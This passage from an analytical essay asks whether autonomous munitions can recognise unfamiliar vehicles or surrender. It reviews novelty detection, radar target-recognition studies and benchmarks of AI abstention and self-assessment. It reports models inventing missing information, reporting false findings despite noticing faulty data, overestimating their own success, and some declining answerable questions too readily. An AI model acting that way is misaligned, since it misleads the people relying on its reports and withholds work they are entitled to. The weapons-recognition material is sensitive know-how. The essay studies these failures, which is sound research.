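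A munition also cannot hold fire indefinitely. When its fuel runs low, it must land, destroy itself or crash, and a crash with a live warhead may kill someone who was never assessed as a target. Some loitering munitions can return and land, but for the others, holding fire is safe only if planners have set aside somewhere for them to come down.

An enemy who knows that a weapon holds fire at low confidence can exploit this. Crews could drape their launchers in tarpaulins or bolt odd frames onto them until the weapon's confidence fell below the threshold. Camouflage is lawful, and this kind would be cheap. The army using the weapon might respond by lowering the threshold, which would also put civilians at greater risk.

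This is a real military disadvantage, but it does not show that the weapon should fire at low confidence. Human soldiers who hold fire when in doubt can be tricked in the same way, and the law still requires them to hold fire. The threshold also helps the launcher crew more than it helps civilians, because the launcher crew can experiment with disguises, while the drilling crew has no idea that its mast looks like launch rails.

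### Whose recognition it is

Engineers choose the threshold long before the munition meets any vehicle, so it may seem that they recognise the limit and the munition merely applies the threshold. In the same way, a speed limiter holds a lorry to the same maximum in sunshine and in fog, and any understanding of the danger belongs to the people who fitted it, whereas a driver who slows down in fog is responding to the road in front of her.

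With a confidence threshold, the engineers and the munition both contribute to the decision to hold fire. The engineers decide how much risk of a wrongful attack is acceptable, which is a moral judgement that the munition does not make. But they never see the particular target. If the munition holds fire on a launcher half hidden under a tarpaulin, it does so because its classifier computed a confidence of, say, 0.6 from that image. Similarly, Henderson and Horgan's biologist acquired through training the inhibition that stops her from naming an unlikely bird, but she is still the one who hesitates. On the responsiveness reading, it does not matter who instilled the disposition, as long as something in the process detects the difficulty and stops the attack. A weapon with a good threshold can meet the limits condition for ambiguous vehicles in this way.

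In the case of the drilling rig, nobody recognizes the limit of the munition's competence. The engineers never thought of drilling rigs, and the confidence does not fall when one appears. The engineers may know that unknown vehicles exist, but that knowledge is as general as that of a surgeon who tells every patient that surgeons make mistakes. They can act on it by raising the threshold for every vehicle or by keeping the munition on the ground. Neither measure helps the munition tell a rig from a launcher. That would take a test that compares the image with the training pictures instead of comparing the three labels with one another.

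## Whether novelty flags meet the condition

A novelty flag signals that a separate test has found an input to be unlike the training data. The munition then holds fire or refers the image to a person, however confident the classifier is. Researchers call the whole task open-set recognition, which means naming objects of known kinds and rejecting everything else. A good flag would let the munition treat a drilling rig as unfamiliar, which the confidence threshold could not do. How far this answers step 2 depends on how many unfamiliar objects the flag misses, and which ones.

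### Scoring an image for novelty

A novelty flag compares a score for each picture with a threshold. Designers can set the threshold using pictures they held back from training, commonly so that 95% of the pictures of known vehicles pass. They don't need any pictures of unknown vehicles to do this.

The simplest score is the highest of the three logits that the classifier computes before softmax. Suppose 95% of the held-back pictures have a top logit above 3.5, so the designers set the threshold there. An image with logits of −5, 0 and −4 gets a confidence of 0.976 in "launcher", but the system flags it because its top logit is 0. This method uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The rig's logits are 1, 6 and 2, so its top logit is well above the threshold and the system doesn't flag it.

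Another score measures how far an image's features lie from those of known vehicles. Suppose the launchers in the training pictures average 2.0 for the wheels feature and 2.2 for the long-structure feature, and that each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. For an image with features *f*₁ and *f*₂, the distance *d* from the launchers is given by

*d*² = (*f*₁ − 2.0)²/0.3² + (*f*₂ − 2.2)²/0.3².

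This is a simple case of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a difference relative to the usual variation among launchers. The munition calculates the distance to each known category and keeps the smallest. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of launchers lie within a distance of about 2.4. The rig has a value of 2 for both features, so its distance is 0.67, which is closer to the average launcher than most launchers are.

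The two scores can give opposite results. If another view doubles both of the rig's features to 4, the rig's top logit rises to 12, so it looks more familiar by that measure. But its distance from the launchers also rises, to about 9, which would trigger the flag as long as no other category is nearer.

Designers can also add "unknown" as a fourth category and train the network on assorted other objects with that label. The system then flags an input whenever "unknown" gets the highest logit.

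To compare novelty flags without choosing a threshold, researchers use a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen novel image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### Detecting that something familiar is missing

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, argue that flags based on the highest logit succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. The munition's network has features for wheels and long structures because these helped separate the training categories. It has no feature for a drill bit. An unknown object usually leaves many familiar features inactive, which lowers the highest logit.

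In a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, an average of about ten features responded strongly to each test image of a known object, but only six did for images from the other four classes.

In another experiment, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including aeroplanes, dogs and trains, and then blurred the object in each picture but not the background. If blurring the object changed a feature, the feature must have depended at least partly on the object. They used this to explain the low logits of pictures from seven novel kinds. The lowest top logit among these pictures was about 7.5 points below the average for the category the network had chosen. Weak responses from features that normally respond to objects of that category accounted for 6.2 of those points.

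Dietterich and Guyer compare this with a 1970 experiment in which Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper raised kittens among stripes that were either all vertical or all horizontal. The cats were later almost blind to lines at right angles to the ones they had grown up with.

If the hypothesis is right, a novel object with enough familiar parts will go unflagged. The drilling rig goes unflagged because it has wheels and a long steel structure, and its drill bit, pump and hoses make no difference. A novel object can also go unflagged because it stands next to a familiar one, which activates the familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in an image first and scoring each on its own. This would help with a rig parked beside a real launcher, but not with a rig on an empty road.

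The hypothesis also implies false alarms, because anything that hides a known object removes familiar features. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, their flag's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54. A launcher under a tarpaulin may therefore raise the flag even though its category is known. Holding fire on it is safe enough, but such false alarms make the flag less informative.

Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, use the term "familiarity trap" for the tendency of close relatives of known species to go unflagged. They trained networks on about 210,000 photographs of 745 bird species and tested them on species absent from the training photographs. When the new species belonged to the same genus as a known one, the AUROC was only 0.68. For insects it was 0.75. More distant species were generally easier to flag, but plants and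 fungi were harder to flag than animals unrelated to birds. Lang and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned features of plants from the backgrounds of the bird photographs.

The civilian vehicles most at risk from an autonomous weapon are those that resemble targets, and a novelty flag is most likely to miss them.

### A thousand encounters

Li and colleagues, whose small network could barely distinguish unfamiliar dogs from the cats it was trained on, also tested fourteen much larger networks, including several of the best then available. These networks could recognise the 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They were tested on three collections of other images: textures such as stripes, photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, and objects outside the 1,000 kinds. The threshold let 95% of images of the 1,000 kinds pass.

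When the flag used the classifier's confidence, an average of 66.5% of the novel images also passed. With the highest logit and two similar scores, the average was still over 60%. The rate varied a good deal with the type of image. For example, flags based on the highest logit let through about half of the textures but nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar objects.

One problem is that these scores respond to doubt between known categories. Many ImageNet photographs show several known objects at once, so a network can reasonably be uncertain about the label even though nothing in the picture is new. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with those of unfamiliar objects, the scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of around 0.6. The opposite error also occurred when a small network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence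 that it had for real trucks.

Suppose the munition's flag performs at about this average, and 50 of the 1,000 objects it encounters are novel. It flags 5% of the 950 familiar vehicles, or about 47. It misses 60% of the 50 novel objects, or 30, and flags the other 20. Only 20 of the roughly 67 flags are therefore correct. An operator who reviewed them would find an ordinary tank or truck about seven times out of ten, and might soon stop looking carefully.

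About 930 objects pass, and 30 of them are novel. That is 3.2%, compared with 5% before, so the flag has cut the share of novel objects by well under half. It would be hard to argue that a sentry who failed to notice three out of every five unfamiliar vehicles could recognise the limits of her competence, even on a reading of the condition that excuses her for missing faint signs.

Even a flag this weak can save lives. Weapon A, from the earlier comparison, makes 39.5 wrongful attacks in 1,000 engagements when 5% of the cases are unfamiliar. If it held fire at every flag and kept the same error rates on the vehicles it did not flag, it would make about 27, slightly fewer than the 28.5 made by Weapon B, which recognises every unfamiliar case. The advantage disappears when unfamiliar cases are common. At 30%, Weapon A with the flag would make about 115 wrongful attacks and Weapon B would make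 21.

The calculation also assumes that the novel vehicles that pass unflagged are no more likely than the others to look like targets. Given the familiarity trap, they probably are more likely to, in which case the calculation overstates how well the flag works.

### What improves a flag

Novelty flags have improved as classifiers have. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that those that recognised known objects more accurately were generally better at flagging novel ones. The relationship was roughly linear up to about 75% accuracy, beyond which the data used in early training mattered more. The early training of some of the best networks had included the supposedly novel kinds of object, which gave them an unfair advantage.

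Lang and colleagues report that Vaze and others had found the same link and shown that a well-trained ordinary classifier matched many methods designed for detecting novelty. But Lang and colleagues also found an exception, which shows that detection does not depend on accuracy alone. They discouraged a network from learning features that related species share, which pushed new species away from their closest known relatives. Up to a point, a stronger push improved detection but made the network worse at naming the birds it was trained on.

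Larger networks also do better, but the improvement with size is slow, and many unfamiliar objects still go unflagged. A flag based on the highest logit missed 85% of them in the smallest of the fourteen networks and 45% in the largest.

An easier remedy is to train the network on more classes than it has to recognise. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on ten classes and another on those ten plus 80 more, then tested how well each could tell the original ten from a further ten that neither had seen. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the flag didn't use the logits for those classes. The munition's designers could similarly train its network on every other kind of vehicle they can find pictures of.

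Other remedies have worked less well:

- **Choosing better features.** The distance score counts every feature, including many that are irrelevant to a given kind of novelty. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful features, the AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But they needed pictures of the novel objects to choose them, and the best features for one collection made the flag worse on others.
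- **Adding an "unknown" category.** As the earlier test with cups and hamsters showed, this fails for novel objects unlike the examples of "unknown" in training.
- **Training for doubt.** Li and colleagues also trained a network to be uncertain about a large set of miscellaneous images. It became better at flagging most kinds of novel object, but its accuracy on altered pictures of known objects fell by over 10%. For a munition, those would be launchers seen through dust or in poor light.
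- **Measuring doubt about the network itself.** Some methods treat the network's learned settings as uncertain and flag images on which plausible settings disagree. As the amount of training data grows, the settings become more certain and this signal fades, although there are as many unknown objects in the world as before.

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods test for the wrong thing. They test whether the features are unusual or the label is doubtful, when they should test whether the image comes from somewhere other than the training data. This criticism is fair, but a flag can still be useful if the two kinds of test would often give the same result.

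### What any flag must assume

Poor results with today's networks might only mean that nobody has found the right method. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) examines what any method could achieve. In its setting, a learner is trained on as many known objects as it needs but no unknown ones, and must then tell known from unknown in a mixture of both.

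Novelty detection can be provably impossible to learn even if no unknown object ever looks exactly like a known one. A finite set of training pictures leaves gaps, and the pictures don't show whether an object that looks partway between two known launchers is another launcher or a drilling rig. A learner that accepts all such objects as launchers may accept rigs, and one that rejects them all may reject launchers.

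They also show that if a share *α* of the objects is unknown, then for every method there is a possible world in which its expected error rate is at least *α*(1 − *α*). With *α* at 5%, this is 4.75%. A munition without a flag would treat every object as known and be wrong 5% of the time. So a method that assumes nothing about how unknown objects differ from known ones is not guaranteed to do much better than having no flag.

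Detection is possible under some assumptions, for example that every unknown object differs from every known one by more than a certain distance, which the designers know. The learner can then draw a ball of that radius around each training picture and accept only what falls inside one of the balls. It never accepts an unknown object, and with enough pictures it accepts nearly all the known ones.

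Another assumption is that known objects become rarer only gradually towards the edge of their range, and that the designers know how abruptly their frequency can change. Few known objects then lie close to the unknown ones, so the learner can limit what it accepts to the regions where known objects are common. A similar result holds if the frequency of unknown objects changes gradually instead.

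Under either assumption, the number of pictures needed may depend on facts about the world that the designers don't know. They can calculate a sufficient number in advance only if they also know a limit on how much the known objects vary.

Garov and Chaudhuri read their results optimistically. Real data may well have helpful properties like these, which would explain why flags work as often as they do. But the assumptions are hardest to justify where the munition most depends on them. The designers can't know how far unknown vehicles are from launchers without knowing something about vehicles they have never thought of. In the two-feature example the distance is zero, because a real launcher can have exactly the same features as the rig.

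The theorem applies to people as well as machines. A person who had only ever seen tanks, launchers and supply trucks would face the same gaps. When soldiers do better, it is because they know a great deal about wells, farms, building sites and what people use vehicles for. The proof therefore supports the claim that pictures of targets are not enough to learn from, but not the stronger claim that machines can never detect novelty.

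### Tests on military vehicles

Most of this evidence comes from photographs of animals and household objects. Two recent American studies tested novelty flags on synthetic aperture radar images of military vehicles. This type of radar can image the ground day or night and in any weather. Both studies used MSTAR, a public collection of these images from the late 1990s, and simulated versions of them.

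Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, work mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories. They trained networks to recognise ten kinds of vehicle from simulated radar images to which they had added heavy noise. Their flag measured the distance from an image's features to those of the nearest training image, and they set the threshold so that about 1% of images like the training data would raise it. They reported detailed results for four of the networks:

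| Test images | Share that raised the flag | Correctly named, no flag | Correctly named, flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% | 69–83% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 83–100% | 92–98% |
| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 76–92% | 52–78% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 36–100% | 25–80% |
| Photographs of small objects, or random noise | 100% | – | – |

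The flag worked perfectly on images unrelated to the task, but it was a much worse guide to whether the network could name a vehicle. Removing the noise triggered the flag on up to 92% of the simulated images, although the networks named almost all of these correctly. At the steeper angle, the network that produced the most flags was also the most accurate.

The real images from similar angles are the best guide to what a weapon would encounter. The most accurate of the four networks misidentified 172 of these 1,345 images. The novelty test flagged about 96 of those errors and missed the other 76, and it also flagged about 336 images that the network had identified correctly. A munition that rejected flagged identifications would have avoided over half of its mistakes, but it would also have rejected more than three correct identifications for each mistake avoided. Rainey and colleagues conclude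 that their flag is not a good proxy for whether data lie outside the network's task. The flag was still somewhat informative on these real images, since all four networks were less accurate on the ones it flagged. However, none of the tests included a military or civilian vehicle of an unknown kind.

Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, tested networks on unknown vehicles, which radar engineers call confusers. The networks had to identify ten kinds of target and reject everything else. Their training also included three kinds of confuser and a penalty that pushed them to respond strongly to targets and weakly to confusers. They flagged an image when its features were weak overall, which fits the idea that such flags detect a lack of familiarity.

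A single network trained only on simulated images had an AUROC of 0.823. Adding 250 real images raised it to 0.912, and averaging 25 such networks raised it to 0.952. These results are good, and far better than those for closely related birds. The combined system named 92% of the targets correctly when it didn't have to reject confusers. When it also had to reject them at a fixed threshold, it was right only about 74% of the time, or 76% with a more elaborate way of combining the networks. Flynn and colleagues attribute much of the difference to confusers that the system mistook for two particular kinds of target. A system with a high AUROC can therefore still mistake a confuser for a target, which is the error that would kill a drilling crew.

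Real operations would probably be harder. The simulated images in both studies are unusually realistic, and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) warns that this is unlikely in practice, where vehicles may differ from their computer models. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduces a larger collection of radar images, also cautions that success under MSTAR's ideal conditions does not show that the recognition problem is solved.

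*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) gives a reason for caution. Shaya trained and tested a modern network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground around it. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a collection covering 40 kinds of civilian vehicle, a network's accuracy fell from 96.8% in the scenes it had trained on to 22.8% in new ones. Blanking out the background instead of the vehicle raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%.

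Shaya did not test a novelty flag, but a flag that relies on such features would probably have the same weakness. It might mark a familiar launcher as novel because the field around it is unfamiliar, and miss an unfamiliar rig in a familiar field.

Another of Shaya's experiments tested the effect of gaps in the training data. When the network was trained on images of most vehicles from the test angle but had none from that angle for a few, it identified those few correctly only 9.0% of the time at the widest gap between angles. When it had no images from that angle for any vehicle, the figure was 22.4%. The network misidentified most images of the few vehicles as kinds it had been trained on from that angle. Filling most of the gaps in a target library can therefore make recognition worse for the vehicles whose gaps remain.

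Flags do better on some other military problems. In *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) identified drones by the radio signals they exchange with their operators. With 25 types of drone, their system was 95.12% accurate when every type was known and 96.08% accurate when some were not. As part of the training, they generated artificial signals that imitate unknown drones and trained the system on those it got wrong. Drones may be much easier to tell apart by their transmissions than trucks are by their shape from above. The result is encouraging for a weapon that shoots down drones, but it has little bearing on one that looks for vehicles on a road.

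### Novelty that matters and novelty that doesn't

Rainey and colleagues found that an input's novelty is an imperfect guide to whether a system can handle it competently, even when the system only has to name a vehicle. Novelty is a worse guide when the system has to decide whether to kill, which is the harder task that the limits condition concerns.

The munition might find a tank of a kind that appeared thousands of times in its training, but whose crew have climbed out and are standing in front of it with their hands up. The law of war forbids attacking people who are surrendering. But the hull, turret and tracks still activate the familiar features and the top logit is high, so the tank may well not trigger the novelty flag. An unusual paint pattern on a launcher may trigger it, even though the paint has no bearing on whether the launcher is a lawful target.

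The flag detects statistical novelty, meaning a difference from the training data, but the limits condition concerns morally relevant novelty, which bears on whether the attack is permissible. A soldier who sees the crew surrendering may not find the scene unusual. She may have accepted a dozen surrenders, and she holds fire because she understands what raised hands mean. The scene is within her competence but outside the munition's, because the munition can only identify vehicles. Similarity to training pictures of tanks is no evidence that identifying the vehicle is enough to judge whether the attack is permissible.

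A designer might reply that the flag should be based on the whole scene. If the training pictures showed tanks on the move, people standing in front of one would be unusual enough to trigger a sensitive flag. But so would a crew repairing a track or eating lunch, fresh snow, or a tank parked beside a haystack. To flag the surrender without flagging these other scenes, somebody has to decide which differences count.

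Li and colleagues point out that every new image differs from all earlier ones in some way, so a novelty flag needs a description of the image that keeps only the relevant differences. They imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and ten breeds of cat. A model that records how common each breed is will typically score any dog as 100 times more novel than any cat, because there are so many breeds of dog. This is useless if the aim is to notice animals that are neither. They conclude that the definition of novelty is "ultimately user-defined". For a weapon, the definition would have to cover whatever could make an attack wrong.

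Designers can write part of that definition by training a detector for raised hands and white flags, and they should. But that would only make surrender another known category, and the same difficulty would arise with a wounded crew who cannot raise their hands, or with children playing on the tank. People can recognise such cases without having been told about them, because they know why the rules exist.

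Despite this objection, a flag that stops some attacks on drilling crews is worth having, even if it does nothing for people who surrender. The objection also has less force where neither surrender nor the presence of civilians is likely, as with missiles over open sea. But it shows that a weapon with a perfect detector of statistical novelty (an AUROC of 1) could still be unable to recognise some of the situations that the limits condition is about.

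A defender could make the flag so strict that the munition attacked only when the scene was almost identical to a training picture. The munition would then be like the timid archer who never shoots beyond five metres. Even then, it might still attack the surrendering crew, because a few raised arms change far less of the image than a coat of paint does.

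## Whether general-purpose models escape the closed-world assumption

A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that step 2 describes old software. Given an image of the surrendering tank crew, a current large model may well describe people surrendering, although nobody gave it a surrender category. Given an image of the drilling rig, it may describe a heavy truck with a folded mast, perhaps for drilling wells.

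### Matching images to descriptions

Earlier general-purpose vision-language models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, match images with text. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and another turns a phrase into a list of the same length. Training on enormous numbers of captioned pictures from the internet adjusts both networks until a picture and its caption get lists that point in nearly the same direction. To classify a new image, the model computes the cosine of the angle between the image's list and each candidate phrase's list, then picks the phrase with the highest cosine. Designers can change the phrases without retraining the model.

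Suppose the designers list the phrases "a tank", "a rocket launcher" and "a supply truck", and the rig's cosines with these are 0.22, 0.27 and 0.24. The model multiplies the cosines by a constant, say 100, and applies softmax. Its confidence in "a rocket launcher" is then about 0.95, much as it was with the old classifier. If the designers add "a drilling rig", which has a cosine of 0.31, that phrase gets 0.98 and "a rocket launcher" falls to 0.02. In this example the model could already distinguish a rig from a launcher, and it misclassified the rig only because the list lacked the right phrase.

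Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that the closed-world assumption has moved from the training data to the list of phrases. They tested six vision-language models on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. Each model classified every photograph twice, once with all 1,000 class names on the list and once with the correct name removed, so that any answer was wrong. They then tried to filter out the wrong answers with a threshold on the model's uncertainty. When the threshold let through 95% of the correct answers from the first round, roughly half of everything that passed was an error from the second. Even for the best model, this works out to about 53% of the photographs with a missing name getting through, only a little better than the novelty flags on ordinary classifiers.

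The test is harsh because ImageNet contains over a hundred dog breeds, which gives a model that cannot answer "beagle" many similar wrong answers to choose from. But a rig also resembles a launcher, so an autonomous weapon could face the same difficulty.

As Miller and colleagues added related names to the list, the models got worse both at naming objects and at rejecting those whose names were missing. Adding 2,500 meaningless strings such as "braxl" as decoys worked better. For one model, the decoys cut wrong answers in the second round from 50,000 to about 22,900, but accuracy in the first round fell from 76.8% to 68.4%.

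More recent methods use a language model to suggest what might turn up outside the list. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) extends this to models that take images as well as text. If asked what else might look like a rocket launcher from above, such a model could well suggest a crane, a timber lorry or a drilling rig. This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody thought of rigs, because the list no longer depends only on the designers' imagination.

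Suggesting objects helps only if the matching model can recognize them. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 vision-language models on about 30,000 images covering 560 concepts. All 37 did worse on a harder subset of the images. Newer models were not necessarily better, and a model that improved overall did not necessarily improve in every category.

### Answering in free text

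The large multimodal models behind today's chatbots and agents feed the image into a language model, which writes its answer one word fragment at a time. They still use softmax, but to assign probabilities to many thousands of fragments, which can combine into any description, including "none of these" or "I can't tell".

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) compares how accurately models classify images when they answer freely and when they are given a list of classes. On 31,250 images, LLaVA-OV was right 62% of the time when it answered freely and 43% of the time with the list. InternVL3.5 did slightly better with the list, at 64% compared with 59%. Models given the list sometimes gave an answer that was not on it, which the munition's classifier cannot do.

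To score the free answers, the researchers had to convert each into a class by comparing its text with the class names. A weapon needs a similar step to turn a description into a decision on whether to attack. If the software picks the target category nearest in meaning, it may classify a "truck with a long steel frame on its back" as a rocket launcher, which brings back the closed-world assumption. Designers can avoid this by having the weapon attack only when the description clearly identifies a launcher, but that rule protects the drilling crew only if the model's descriptions are cautious when the evidence is ambiguous.

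### Questions with no right answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often language models decline to answer when they should. It tests 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A good response would point out the omission.

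Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones, and models given extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained less. Two of these abstained 24% less often on average than the models they were built from, and the drop extended even to mathematics, where reasoning training helps most. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Doubt sometimes appeared in their written reasoning but not in the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represented whether a problem was solvable but failed to abstain when it wasn't. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewarded definite answers too much. An instruction describing when to abstain did help.

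Those models are now old, and some current ones do far better. In *EarthRecord*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (November 2026) tested twelve models on 238 questions about how the land had changed at 56 sites. The models could write and run their own programs on up to four decades of raw satellite data. Twelve of the questions had too few clear observations to support any conclusion, and each model attempted these three times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly declined to answer in 35 of its 36 attempts, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash declined in only 5. Opus 5.5 also got 89% of the 226 answerable questions right, so a general reluctance to answer doesn't explain its result.

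Three OpenAI models declined all 36 times, but they also declined in 46% to 67% of their attempts at a set of answerable questions that required mapping something from the images. They usually gave up after two or three steps without looking at a picture. When they did answer these questions, they were right at least 85% of the time, but they were too cautious about which ones they answered.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) comes closer to the problem of the rig. Its multiple-choice questions always offered the option of abstaining, and in one version the researchers replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. A model competent in the subject should have detected that no option was correct. Across eight current models, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra. Astra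 abstained on 63% of the questions when the right answer was there and on about 74% when it wasn't. Some of the 63% may reflect gaps in its knowledge of Arctic science. But Astra was only about 1.2 times as likely to abstain when the right answer was missing, so its abstentions were very weak evidence that something was wrong with the options.

The wording of a question can also reveal that it has no answer. *MMOOC* (2026) tests whether multimodal models refuse unanswerable questions about images, and in one version the models get the question without the image. Several still did well, so they may have been relying on the phrasing or on a general tendency to refuse. With the images, the models had most trouble when the uncertainty concerned space and physical context. That is discouraging because a munition would have to work out from a camera image what a folded mast is for, without an oddly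 worded question to signal that the answer may be uncertain.

### When the data are wrong

The satellite test also included an experiment on a limit less obvious than missing data. For 22 questions, Zhang and colleagues altered the data from one satellite, usually by scaling its values from 2018 onwards by up to 20%. Nothing had changed on the ground, and comparing the data with another satellite's would have exposed the fault in every case.

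After the data were altered, models gave wrong answers to 53.5% of the questions they had answered correctly every time with the original data, nearly always erring in the direction of the altered values. Opus 5.5 got the smallest share wrong, 7 out of 21. But it may not have detected the alteration in the other 14 either, because each time it had already answered correctly without any data, or the right answer was that nothing had changed.

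In one case, where the data from the Terra satellite had been altered, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol noted that a second satellite "diverges from Terra in recent years" but still reported the false decline in vegetation. Among the wrong attempts in such cases, 21% mentioned the break in the data and only 3.5% attributed it to the instrument. On the responsiveness reading, mentioning a warning sign is not enough to meet the limits condition. A munition that recorded "mast unusual for a launcher" and then dived on the rig would be like the soldier who sees that a vehicle is unfamiliar and tosses a coin.

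### Predicting one's own success

No one can answer the dog question, whereas the limits condition is about what a particular decision-maker cannot do. Studies of whether models can predict their own success are therefore more directly relevant.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models a decision similar to whether to hold fire. They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of being able to do each. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, but a model that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per contract.

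All the models overestimated their chances of success, although most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could do. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models' choices were close to rational given their own estimates, so their bad decisions came mostly from wrong estimates. A munition makes the same kind of error when it applies Chow's rule to a mistaken confidence of 0.976.

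Another experiment in the same study asked models to estimate their chances repeatedly while they worked on longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and models with reasoning training were no better than those without. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but achieved it 22% of the time. The best-calibrated estimates came from asking the model to look for bugs in the work. Similarly, asking the munition's model why a vehicle might not be a launcher could work better than asking how sure it is.

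Newer models are still overconfident in the tests available. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) describes agents that looked for ways to forecast investment returns in simulated data. When an agent concluded that it had found one, it also gave a probability that its forecasts would beat a simple historical average:

| Model | Average stated probability | How often the forecasts won |
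|---|---|---|
| Opus | 59% | 41% |
| Sol | 69% | 48% |
| Terra | 66% | 35% |

The agents' stated probabilities added almost no information to their yes-or-no answers. Returns are hard to forecast, so these figures probably exaggerate how overconfident the same models would be about vehicles. In the satellite test, where the tasks were more like target recognition, every model's confidence was somewhat informative, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.85 for separating right answers from wrong ones.

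Current models still fall short on ordinary work too. The research group Epoch AI has tried them on its own regular tasks, which include graphic design and planning research (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a November round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The evidence is mixed on whether a model can catch its mistakes by reviewing its work. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before a task tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, though the difference was not always significant. In an experiment by Barkan and colleagues on longer programming tasks, several Claude Sonnet models became better at telling successes from failures when they reviewed their submitted answers. A second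 look by the same model would therefore be an uncertain check on its choice of target.

### What a munition can carry

These results come mostly from very large models running in data centres. A loitering munition has a small battery and little room for a computer, and once it starts to dive it has only seconds to change course. In the satellite test, the models took about one to twenty minutes per question. Identifying a single vehicle would take far less work than answering those questions, but generating even a short written description takes longer than running a small classifier once. Limited power and time therefore favour a small detector with fixed categories, which is also the design that most research on target recognition assumes.

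A designer could use a smaller language model instead. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with about nine billion parameters, had the largest gap between prediction and result. It overestimated its success rate by 38 percentage points on one set of tasks and 41 on a harder set. Another model of similar size was off by 22 and 24 points, while the much larger GLM-5.2 was off by 13 and 15. If this pattern holds for images, the models that are easiest to fit on board a weapon will be the least accurate at estimating their own limits.

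The munition could also send its pictures to a large model by radio. An enemy can jam the link, though it would be easy to program the munition to hold fire if that happened. A bigger problem is that a link good enough to carry a picture to a data centre could usually carry it to a person as well. The large model would be most useful when hundreds of munitions were in the air and too few people were available to look at every picture.

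In a February 2026 statement about its dealings with the US Department of War, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". It accepted that such weapons may prove critical for national defence, and said it had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. The objection was about how often the systems fail, so better systems could in principle meet it.

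### From "cannot" to "how often"

Models that write free text are clear counterexamples to "structurally cannot" if the phrase means that a machine has no output for the unknown. They can write that a vehicle fits none of the target categories, and Opus 5.5 declined to answer nearly every question that the satellite data could not settle. Models that match images against a list of phrases are not counterexamples by themselves, since they still have to pick a phrase.

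The claim that a machine lacks the features needed to detect an unfamiliar object is also no longer true in general. A model that has learned from pictures and text about wells, farms and building sites has much of the background knowledge that helps a soldier recognise a rig. It will still have gaps, and the tests by Luo and colleagues suggest that newer models don't always have fewer.

The evidence best supports the third reading, that training does not reward recognising the unknown, as a description of how developers have trained their models. The reasoning models of 2025 even got worse at abstaining. But developers can change how they train. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for answering "I don't know" and gives it a sentence stating how risky a mistake would be, so that it can learn to abstain more readily when more is at stake.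 Chow's rule also makes abstention depend on the risk of a mistake, but expresses that risk as a number.

So step 2 is false if it is extended to all current AI. An opponent of autonomous weapons can replace it with the claim that these models fail to recognise their limits too often to be trusted with killing. The altered satellite data and the missing Arctic answers support that claim. However, the opponent still needs a standard for how often is too often, and evidence from tests on aerial images of vehicles in which an enemy tries to deceive the model. The opponent would also have to test the claim again with each new model.

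## Whether soldiers under stress know their own limits

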